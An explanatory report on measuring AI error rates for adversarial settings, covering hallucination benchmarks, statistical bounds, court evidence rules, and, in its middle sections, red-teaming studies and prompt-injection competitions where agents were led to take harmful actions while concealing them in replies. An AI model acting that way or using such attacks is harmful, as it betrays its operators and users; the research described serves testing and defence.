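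An average is also a poor guide for a firm that couldn't survive a single large loss, or for an agency with the same flaw in all its decisions. Suppose an agency saves $20 on each of 100,000 decisions, or $2 million in total. If a court rejected its method, reopening them all at $500 each would cost $50 million, so the agency breaks even on average if the chance of such a ruling is 4%. Making more decisions doesn't average out this risk, as it would with unrelated mistakes, because one ruling affects them all.

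### What review leaves behind

If a draft has an error rate of p and a reviewer misses a share m of the errors, the error rate after review is p × m. The version of GPT-4o that Liu and colleagues tested got 1.23% of its citations wrong. To reduce that to 0.16%, a reviewer could miss no more than 13% of the errors. Liu and colleagues' best automatic checker missed 15.6%, which would leave an error rate of 0.19%. That checker would be good enough for a system with a 0.5% error rate, since it would leave 0.08%.

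A $500 review would also cut the firm's saving from $2,000 to $1,500, lowering the break-even error rate for the finished brief from 0.16% to 0.12%. With a reviewer who misses 15.6% of errors, the draft can have an error rate of up to about 0.77%. The review is worth its cost here because it lets the firm use a system with nearly five times the error rate it could accept without review.

These calculations treat m as a fixed number, but it depends on which errors the system makes. Suppose 1% of a system's citations are wrong. Half of these are obvious fakes, which the reviewer always catches, and half are plausible distortions of real cases, which he always misses. He therefore misses 50% of the errors, and 0.5% of the citations are still wrong after review. A new version of the system makes no obvious fakes but just as many plausible distortions. This halves the error rate before review,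 but the reviewer now misses every error, so the rate after review is still 0.5%.

A second reviewer helps less if they tend to miss the same errors as the first. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, only 4% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 20% do when they check in the same way and miss the same errors.

The check in *Concord* shows how a careful review can still miss errors. According to Dukanovic, the lawyers opened the link, read the article, confirmed that it supported Chen's point, and corrected the volume and page numbers in the citation, but they didn't notice that the title and authors were wrong. They also missed wording errors in two other citations. Van Keulen found it hard to understand how a human check could have missed a completely different title. Perhaps the lawyers were checking whether the source supported the claim, and a working link to a good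 source made the rest of the citation look correct.

The Michigan results are consistent with this problem too. Staff had a part in more than 22,000 of the fraud findings, and 44% of those were wrong. The software alone was wrong in 85% of its findings, but staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the comparison doesn't measure how many errors they caught. Staff who start from an averaged income figure and don't question it will repeat the software's mistake.

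The risk that remains after review depends on whether the opponent can find what the reviewer missed. If the reviewer catches 80% of errors and the opponent independently finds 80% of the rest, the opponent finds 16% of the original errors. If he has the same blind spots as the reviewer, he finds none. A firm can't count on shared blind spots, because the opponent chooses his own methods and may know the subject better, as Rudge did.

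### When to decline to answer

A system can also avoid errors by leaving a claim out or passing it to a person when it isn't sure. Let q be the chance that its answer is right, B the gain from a right answer, and L the loss if an opponent finds a wrong one. Declining to answer gains and loses nothing. Answering is worth, on average,

qB − (1 − q)dL

This is above zero when

q > dL / (B + dL)

In the brief, the $2,000 saving comes to $50 per claim. With a $40,000 loss and an 80% chance of detection, the expected loss from an error, dL, is $32,000, so the system should include a claim only if it is more than 99.84% likely to be right. If the only reader is a colleague who finds every error and repairs it for $100, the threshold is 67%.

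That is stricter than the 50% break-even rate for the same colleague, because the earlier calculation counted the time saved on wrong claims as well as right ones. If a person must spend $20 worth of time on each claim the system leaves out, the threshold drops to 53% for the friendly reader but only to 99.78% for the hostile one.

To use such a threshold, the system needs reliable estimates of its own accuracy. A model that reports 99.9% confidence when it is right 98% of the time will include claims it should have left out. Telling those two rates apart takes many test cases.

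### How often models guess

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the AI evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess when they don't know the answer. It uses factual questions from fields including law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right, which also include partial answers and questions it declined.

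In late 2026 the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. Some leading models guess much more. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Those two figures predate the current version of the test, which omits questions that had become too easy.

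The table applies these rates to the imaginary brief, with each model lacking the right answer for two of the 40 claims. That 5% is an invented figure.

| Model | Guesses when it doesn't know | Wrong claims | Chance the opponent finds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 0.2% | 6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 0.55% | 16% |
| Command A+ | 14% | 0.7% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | 2.6% | 56% |
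| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 4.6% | 78% |

Even the most cautious model's error rate is slightly above the 0.16% break-even rate. These figures aren't forecasts for real briefs, because in practice the models would differ in how often they lack the answer, and a lawyer would normally let them search a legal database.

A model that answers more questions correctly can still be the worse choice. Claude Fable 5.1, at maximum effort, had the highest accuracy on the test, at 68%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong and given no full answer to the other 10%. Its guessing rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, was therefore about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a guessing rate of 11%, which implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

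Fable 5.1 is better if wrong answers carry no penalty, but Carbon is better once a wrong answer loses more than about half of what a right answer gains. If a wrong answer loses ten times what a right one gains, Carbon still has a small net gain over the whole test, while Fable 5.1 has a large net loss. Above about 13 times, even Carbon would do better to answer no questions than to answer as it does now, and the ratio in the brief is 640.

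The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, which is a ratio of one. A model therefore scores best by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure, a threshold far too low for a hostile reader. Tests that count only right answers encourage even more guessing, because declining can never raise the score. Live in the Future reports that a team led by Adam Tauman Kalai made this argument in *Nature* in April 2026.

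Hallucination rates from different sources may not be comparable. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI had edited its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, changing the model's rate from 4.2% to 2% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of performance. Artificial Analysis's figures for these models are many times higher, partly because it divides wrong answers by the number of questions the model failed to get right, not by all questions. A model that answers 98% of questions correctly and guesses wrong on the rest has a rate of 100% by that method and 2% as a share of all questions. For the break-even calculation, a buyer needs the share of all claims that are wrong.

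Some newer tests penalise errors more like a hostile reader would. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers. This version has 120 private tasks from 24 practice areas, and work that contains one material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

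## Testing a system that will face an opponent

A firm that needs an error rate below 0.16% can test its system by running it on cases with known answers and counting the mistakes. Even if the system makes none, its true error rate may be above zero, so the firm needs to know how high that rate could still be.

Suppose a system makes no errors in N independent trials. If its true error rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^N. Statisticians commonly rule out any p that would make the result less than 5% likely, so the highest rate they can't rule out solves

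(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/N

If a system makes no errors in N trials, its error rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. *Missing data as data* credits this *rule of three* to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule gave the earlier limit of 2.3% (3/129) for the 129 web environments where no attack got past Anthropic's safeguards.

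For a target error rate of 0.16%, the firm needs to test 3/0.0016, or about 1,900, claims without an error. Allowing for one error raises this to about 3,000 claims. The test is hard to pass even for a system that meets the target. A system with a true error rate of 0.1% would get through 1,900 claims without an error only 15% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, its error rate would have to be about 0.012%, less than a tenth of the target.

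The claims also have to be independent. The firm could get 1,900 claims from 48 briefs of 40 claims each, but errors may cluster in a few briefs. In the earlier example, one brief in 50 contained all the errors, and the average error rate was 0.5%, three times the target. A random set of 48 briefs would contain no errors 38% of the time. Taking one claim from each of 1,900 briefs avoids this problem.

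Finally, whoever marks the test has to notice the errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If the firm's checker catches only half of all errors, finding none in 1,900 claims supports an upper limit of 0.32% on the error rate, not 0.16%.

### Why an opponent changes the test

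The rule of three assumes that the test cases resemble those the system will meet in use. That can be true when an opponent only reads finished briefs, but not when he chooses the inputs. In the earlier billing example, where the system failed on one bill in 10,000, a random test of 1,900 bills would have an 83% chance of missing the weakness. The insurer would then correctly conclude that fewer than 0.16% of ordinary bills go wrong, but that limit wouldn't apply to the bills a dishonest supplier chose to submit.

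In an adversarial test, people or programs search for a system's failures instead of checking it on a random sample. Security engineers call these testers a *red team*. The result depends heavily on the conditions they work under, so it means little unless the published account states all of them.

| Condition | What to state |
|---|---|
| Access | Whether testers see only final outputs, or also the model's internal numbers and the design of its defences |
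| Attempt budget | How many tries they get per target, and whether they can reuse what they learn on the next one |
| Pay | How much they can earn, and for what |
| Freedom to adapt | Whether they can revise an attack after seeing it fail |
| Success | What has to happen, who decides whether it did, and whether one success in many tries is enough |

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) clearly states most of its assumptions about attackers. Its stronger attacker knows how each defence works, including its decision rules, but can't see the model's internal numbers. This attacker gets up to ten rounds per target and can't carry information from one target to the next. Operators can use these details to judge whether their own opponents would know more or try harder.

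Attacks succeed much more often when the attacker can adapt them to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Most of those defences had let almost nothing through in tests with fixed attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks against several defences on two small models. On one model, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. On the other model, the difference was 11.5 percentage points.

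The definition of success can matter as much as the attack. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts counting a target as broken if any attempt works with counting it only if all of them do. Over five attempts, an attack that works 70% of the time would break a target 99.8% of the time by the first definition and 17% by the second. The first definition suits an attacker who can keep trying, while the second is closer to the needs of one who gets a single chance and wants to be sure it will work.

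Comparisons between attack methods are unreliable when the test conditions differ. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The first method had 392 tries at each goal, while the second had one. Even a method with a 1% chance of success per try would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two figures don't show which method is better.

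An automatic judge usually decides whether each attack succeeded, and its mistakes distort the result too. If attacks truly succeed at rate a, and the judge recognises a share t of the successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures, the measured rate is

ta + f(1 − a)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge labels 80% of attempts correctly on both. But the measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge gives more false alarms on the first system and misses more successes on the second. False alarms matter most when successes are rare. If the true rate is 0.2%, a judge that catches every success but also counts 1% of failures as successes would report about 1.2%, six times the true rate.

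### Two large competitions

One way to find capable attackers is to offer prizes to the public. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan ran a competition with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants tried to make 22 AI agents break their operators' rules in 44 simulated settings, such as shopping or handling medical records. More than 60,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, and every agent broke the rules at least once.

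*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition on the same platform. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped analyse it. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more than 250,000 attempts on 13 models, with at least one success against each.

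| | 2025 competition | Later competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Length | About four weeks | Three weeks |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 60,000 | 8,648 |
| What counted as success | The agent broke a stated rule | Usually, the agent did something harmful and its reply gave no sign of it |
| Who decided | Automated judges, with human experts for appeals | Automated judges |

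At least one success against every model is weaker evidence than it may seem. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the later competition. By the rule of three, they would have had a 95% chance of at least one success even if only one attempt in 4,000 worked. The success rates are more informative, because they ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini in all 37.

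Even these rates depend on what the organisers counted. Participants could see how an agent responded before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted about a quarter of their attempts. The overall success rate was 3.2% across all attempts but 12.8% across submissions.

The requirement that the agent's reply hide the harm also affected the comparison between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those also met the other requirements. Only 24% of Opus 4.5's harmful actions did, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini was 17 times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5 by the official measure, but only about eight times as vulnerable if all harmful actions count. The official measure suits a user who reads every reply and could undo the damage, but the rate of harmful actions is the better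 measure for an operator whose agent sends payments unsupervised.

### Keeping a test from going stale

Competition organisers can save the successful attacks and run them on new models, which is much cheaper than holding another competition. But the saved attacks are a fixed test, and the result depends on which models they originally worked on. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks in the set that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. If a company tested a strong model only with attacks collected from weak ones, the model could get a perfect score and still be vulnerable to other attacks.

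Developers also learn from published attacks. Dziemian and colleagues gave each AI company the attacks that had worked on its own models so that it could fix the weaknesses. This is a good use of the data, but a later model may score well on the same attacks partly because its developer has already seen them.

Organisers can slow this down by keeping some material back. Zou and colleagues planned to keep their ranking of models private and update it through further competitions. Dziemian and colleagues published their test environment but only a small part of the attacks, and they aim to hold a new round every quarter. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes contests of at most ten rounds between attacking and defending programs. Entrants practised on ten scenarios and the organisers scored them on 21 others, so a defence that had only memorised the practice scenarios would have done badly.

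Outsiders can't check whether hidden scenarios are realistic or whether the judge scored them correctly. The organisers can reduce this problem by publishing the old scenarios each time they introduce new ones.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A developer might test 900 requests before releasing a model that will then receive 90,000. Some failures will probably be too rare to appear in the test. Since a model's answers can vary, a request it refuses once may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate how likely these rare failures are from the smaller sample.

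1. For each test request, estimate the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer to that request shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Rank the requests and keep the ten with the highest probabilities. These approximate the *extreme quantiles*, the levels that only a small share of requests exceed. With 1,000 requests, the tenth highest is roughly the level that one request in 100 exceeds.
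3. Convert each probability p to the score −ln(−ln p). Plotted against the logarithm of how rare the request is, the highest scores tend to lie on a straight line.
4. Fit the line, extend it to the number of requests expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

If one request in n has a score above s(n), the fitted line is

s(n) = A + B ln n

where A and B come from the test. Suppose the test puts the elicitation probability at 0.01% for the one-in-100 request and 0.1% for the one-in-1,000 request. On this scale, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor, which is 0.75 here.

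| How rare the request is | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |

The developer should expect the worst of 100,000 requests to produce a harmful answer about 2% of the time, even though no request in the test did so more than about 0.1% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, the forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, it was that close 72% of the time. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the top ten, gave forecasts that were too low in 72% of cases.

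A factor of ten is a wide margin for anyone who must stay below a fixed limit. The forecast also rests on only ten data points, so a different sample of requests could change it considerably. To save computation, most of the experiments measured the chance of getting one particular harmful sentence rather than any harmful answer. The method also assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. That may be reasonable for ordinary users, but an attacker who adapts will send requests outside that distribution as soon as he finds ones that work better.

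Estimating the elicitation probabilities takes a lot of computation when they are very small. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The model complied with 1.6% of the requests when they sampled one answer to each, and complied at least once with 74.0% when they sampled 10,000.

They reduced the work with *importance sampling*. They drew answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then weighted the harmful answers to correct for the alteration. If the original model gives answer x with probability P(x) and the copy gives it with probability Q(x), each harmful answer counts as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1. The estimated rate of harmful answers is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of answers drawn.

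Suppose the original gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the copy gives it once in ten. In 500 answers from the copy, it appears about 50 times, and each appearance counts as 1/1,000 because the copy gives that answer 1,000 times as often. The estimate is 50/1,000 divided by 500, or one in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original, the researchers would have seen no harmful answer 95% of the time. In their experiments, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling to reach the same accuracy.

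The estimates also showed that the chance of a harmful answer can depend heavily on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request to the model Qwen2.5-7B, the chance of a harmful answer rose from 0.02% to 45%. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about other wordings, so testers need estimates for many of them. Importance sampling also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which most customers of AI companies don't have. The experiments covered only fairly small models.

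A related method forecasts the effect of more attempts on the same targets. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, made 100 attempts per target and predicted the share that an attacker would break within 1,000. A simple calculation from the observed success rates treats any target that survived 100 attempts as unbreakable, so it tends to be too low. Feng and colleagues instead assume that the targets' success rates follow a smooth curve, with many close to zero but few exactly zero. The share still unbroken after N attempts is then roughly

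(share unbroken after n attempts) × (n/N)^α

where α comes from fitting the curve. If 40% of targets survive 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20% survive 1,000. Over 12 combinations of attacker, model and judge, the forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, against 12.04 for the simple calculation. The fitted α applies only to the attacker, system and set of targets that produced it, so a new kind of attack requires a new fit.

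### Paying people to read as opponents

A firm can also run an adversarial test when an opponent will only read its output. It could hire outside lawyers, give each an AI-drafted brief and a fixed number of hours, and pay them for every error they find. This directly measures the product pd from the earlier formulas, so the firm doesn't need to estimate the error rate and the detection probability separately. The lawyers have to be about as skilled and motivated as a real opponent.

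If the firm saves $2,000 per brief and loses $40,000 each time it is caught, as in the earlier example, it breaks even when it is caught in 5% of briefs. By the rule of three, the rate is below 5% if the readers find nothing in about 60 briefs. Counting briefs instead of errors keeps clustered errors from distorting the result, because a brief with ten errors counts once. If each reading takes five hours at $200 an hour, the test costs $60,000, which the firm recovers from the savings on 30 briefs.

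Testers should spend as many hours looking for errors as a real opponent would, because first impressions can be too favourable. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports on AI systems that attempted the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which included writing a judgment. The judgments at first looked legally valid to the expert jury, but closer reading revealed critical citation errors, including statutes that didn't exist.

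A firm could model its testers' pay on the University of Bern's *ERROR* project, which pays specialists to look for mistakes in published scientific papers, much as software companies pay outsiders who report security flaws. Slashdot's *Pay researchers to spot errors in published papers* quotes a founder of the project, Malte Elson, as saying that the base rate is up to 1,000 Swiss francs per paper, plus a bonus that depends on how serious the errors are. Without that adjustment, a tester could earn more from twenty typing mistakes than from one invented case. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* notes that the papers' authors must agree to take part. Careful authors are probably more willing, so the project's findings may understate how common errors are. A firm testing its own system can avoid this bias by choosing the briefs at random.

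Readers who find no errors may have missed them. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*. On average, the reviewers found three or fewer per paper. They had no stake in finding errors, so hostile readers might do better. A firm can plant errors in its own briefs to estimate how many real ones its readers miss. If it plants 20 and the readers find 12 of them, they are catching about 60%. If they also find six real errors, there were probably about ten, and four remain. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. *Legal Zero-Days* (2025) tests AI reviewers on flaws planted in legislation, with answers that experts wrote in advance.

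Omissions are harder to test for. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a reader can look up a citation in a brief, but nothing in the text reveals an important precedent that the system left out. To find it, someone has to redo the research, which opposing counsel does anyway when preparing a reply. The hired lawyers should therefore also have to draft a reply.

*From Process to Evidence* also argues that statistical methods don't apply to AI-written documents, because each document is particular and a judgement about one doesn't carry over to others. This is a fair objection to using a test result as evidence that a specific brief is sound. But a firm deciding whether to use the system needs to know how often its briefs fail, and it can estimate that from a random sample.

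No published study appears to have given hostile experts a fixed number of hours to find errors in AI-written work in law, auditing or medical claims, and counted what they found. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defence lawyers put 100 queries to Google's NotebookLM and found problems in 66% of the answers. But they were judging whether the tool would help them, and their complaints included wordy answers, which an opponent would have no reason to attack. The closest work on medical claims is probably the inspector general's review of 250 Medicare Advantage denials, but its reviewers were neutral and it didn't test AI.

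### Testers who are weaker or stronger than the opponent

A red team may fail because the system is strong or because the team is weak. The later Gray Swan competition suggests that a test can easily stop too early. For several models, successful attacks became more frequent somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone found an effective attack and reused it. A test that ended after 4,000 attempts would have made those models look safer. The results also depended heavily on a few skilled participants, so a small team without them could have missed the same weaknesses.

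After 1,900 failed attacks, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the likely success rate of further attacks of the same kind by the same people, but not for attacks by someone more skilled. As with hostile readers, the organiser can check the team's ability by giving it a second system with a known weakness. If the team misses that weakness, its failure to break the real system is weak evidence that the real system is safe. A successful attack is easier to interpret because it proves that a weakness exists, no matter who found it.

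Red teams can also be stronger than any likely opponent. In the later competition, participants saw the agent's whole conversation in advance and knew which action they had to provoke. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are. But participants could insert only one message into each conversation, so the bound doesn't cover an attacker who can respond to what the agent does. The prizes in both competitions averaged about $86 per participant, and a criminal who expects to steal millions would invest far more.

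Nasr and colleagues deliberately give their attackers a great deal of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. That is the right approach for someone designing a defence, but an operator who applied the same standard might reject a useful system over a weakness that none of her opponents had the resources to find. Still, an attack that takes a lot of computing power to discover can be easy to copy, as the ring strategy in Go was.

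An operator can deal with this uncertainty by hiring two teams to attack the system. The first gets the access and budget of her most likely opponent, and she uses its success rate in the break-even calculation. The second gets much more of both. If only the second team succeeds, she can use the system for now, but she should fix the weakness before someone publishes the attack.

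## The reliability standards courts apply to AI evidence and document review

Courts rely on each side to attack the other's work, but they don't demand perfection. The reliability they require depends on what a party uses the AI for, and the standard for trial evidence differs from the standard for software that selects documents during discovery. A document search can miss a fifth of the relevant documents and still satisfy a judge, but a client can lose a lawsuit because its lawyer filed invented citations, as happened in *Flycatcher*.

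### Rule 702 and the known error rate

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The party offering the expert, called the *proponent*, must show that it is more likely than not that:

- her specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury
- her testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- she used reliable principles and methods
- her opinion reflects a reliable application of them to the case

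*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that a 2023 amendment put the "more likely than not" standard into the text. Many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury instead of deciding them first.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges how to assess an expert's method. The *Daubert* factors are whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and how widely specialists accept it. The Court set no maximum error rate and didn't treat the factors as a definitive checklist. A judge can admit evidence from a method that is sometimes wrong, partly because the other side can cross-examine the expert and call its own.

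"More likely than not" sets how sure a judge must be that a method is reliable, not how often the method must be right. The judge decides how accurate a reliable method has to be, so she could be certain that a test is right 60% of the time and still exclude it as unreliable.

An error rate measured accurately for one use can mislead in another. Suppose a face-recognition program wrongly matches two different people once in 1,000 comparisons. If detectives compare a camera image with a photograph of one man they already suspect, a false match is unlikely. If they search 50,000 photographs, they should expect about 50 false matches, so a match alone is weak evidence of who was on camera.

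### AI output without an expert

Rule 702 applies if an expert relies on an AI program to reach her opinion, but it doesn't clearly apply if the output reaches the jury without an expert. Furman gives the example of a face-recognition result from a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives the abstract of a forthcoming article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, in which he writes that no rule of evidence squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

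To authenticate an item, a party needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. A certificate can authenticate a computer's output without showing that the output is correct.

The hearsay rule generally stops a witness from repeating what someone else told her to prove that it is true. The committee that drafts federal evidence rules thinks the rule probably doesn't cover AI, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to AI output, so that judges could use their existing hearsay framework to decide which output to admit.

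The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules chose a different solution, a new Rule 707. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, dates the committee's work on AI to October 2023. In May 2025 the committee recommended asking for public comment on the rule. Furman (2025) reported this to the Standing Committee, which supervises federal rule-making, in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. The Standing Committee approved publication in June, according to National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025), and the proposal was published in August.

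The first version applied when a party offered "machine-generated evidence" without an expert and Rule 702 would have applied to the same conclusion from a witness. The court could admit the evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The rule exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

### The dispute over Rule 707

The committee held two hearings and received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Only three supported the rule without reservation, while 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

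Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. WLF (2026), a free-market legal group, observed that the term literally covers a computer printout. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, warned that it would cover routine material such as surveillance footage and electronic health records, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*.

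Commenters also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. The Justice Department told the committee that the problem hadn't appeared in court and that judges could already require an expert. It said it would prefer no rule at all. LexVisio reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already offer AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

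Investigators use Cellebrite software to copy the contents of phones. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that a plain copy may not need an expert, but that if someone feeds the copied data into an AI tool to find patterns or infer relationships, the tool is doing an expert's analysis. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, added that under current law a judge could admit that analysis through an ordinary witness without applying Rule 702.

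Some critics feared that the rule would encourage more of the evidence it was meant to control. If the rule sets out how to get AI output admitted without an expert, more parties may leave the expert out, and their opponents will have nobody to cross-examine. A lawyer can ask a human expert why she ignored a fact or whether she has ever reached the opposite conclusion. He can challenge a program's output by calling his own expert, producing contrary data, or showing that the program has given inconsistent results.

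The committee answered in a draft note to the rule that it doesn't want parties to replace experts with AI, and that a party ordinarily won't be able to meet the requirements without an expert. It conceded that the lack of cross-examination is still a concern, and suggested that judges warn jurors not to assume that output is reliable because a machine produced it. LCJ, a coalition of corporations and defence lawyers, urged the committee in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* to consider whether the other side can meaningfully test admitted AI evidence at trial without an expert to question.

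Whether the fear is justified depends on what judges do now. If they often admit AI output through ordinary witnesses without checking its reliability, Rule 707 would make admission harder. If they usually insist on an expert, the rule could make admission easier by allowing the output in without one. The two sides gave the committee examples and predictions but no count of how often judges do each.

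Testimony for a January 2026 hearing, published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), included the more technical objection that Rule 702's vocabulary suits human experts and that the committee should write separate standards for machines. But many experts use AI, so separate standards would require a judge to apply one test to an expert's opinion and another to the AI output behind it.

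### The revised draft

On May 7, 2026 the committee compared three new versions of the rule.

| Version | Expert needed to get the output admitted | Expert needed in front of the jury |
|---|---|---|
| One | Always | No |
| Two | Ordinarily, but other proof can be enough in exceptional circumstances | No |
| Three | Always | Yes |

Members preferred the second version. It covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence and drops the exemption for simple instruments. The party offering the evidence must give the other side reasonable notice. The rule does not cover facts that a judge can accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps.

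Under the committee's draft note, judges should usually consider whether the training data represent the population involved in the case and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. They should also look at what records the system keeps, whether anyone can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators and the opponent have access to it. A defendant in Corey Pickett's position could use that last point to argue for access to the software.

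If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the proponent hasn't shown it to be reliable. The proponent can overcome this with an expert who describes how developers trained the system and with studies that show a low error rate. A language model's individual answers are hard to explain, so its measured error rate becomes the main evidence of reliability. The committee doesn't say how low the rate must be.

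The committee decided unanimously to keep studying this version instead of publishing it. Its report to the Standing Committee's June meeting listed the rule for information only and recommended no action. The committee planned to hear from technologists and lawyers at a mini-conference, which LexVisio dates to October 15, 2026. Law360's undated *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

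Even if the committee goes ahead, Rule 707 probably can't take effect before December 2029. The revised version needs another round of public comment, and on the committee's timetable, a rule published in summer 2026 would have taken effect in December 2028 at the earliest. In the meantime, judges have to apply the existing rules to AI output offered without an expert witness.

### How software sorts documents

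In discovery, the side that receives a document request must search its own files for relevant documents. A large company may hold millions of emails and messages, so its lawyers usually start with search terms and then review the results.

*Technology-assisted review*, or TAR, reduces how much lawyers have to read. In the traditional method, as described in *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026), lawyers first mark a sample of documents as relevant or not. The software learns from these decisions and ranks the remaining documents, and lawyers read the ones it ranks highest. Some versions also exclude low-ranked documents that no lawyer has read.

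With a language model, lawyers replace the marked sample with a prompt that describes the case and what counts as relevant, and the model applies it to each document. Relativity aiR, a widely discussed product of this kind, gives a recommendation for each document, cites the passages behind it, and explains the reasoning. It also lists assumptions or facts that could change the recommendation. If people check a sample and find mistakes, the lawyers can revise the prompt.

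Courts have accepted the older technology, technology-assisted review (TAR), since Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck first approved it in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* in 2012. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* three years later, he called it "black letter law" that courts will let a party use TAR if it wants to. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, his later decision in *Hyles v. City of New York* left the choice of method to the party that has to search.

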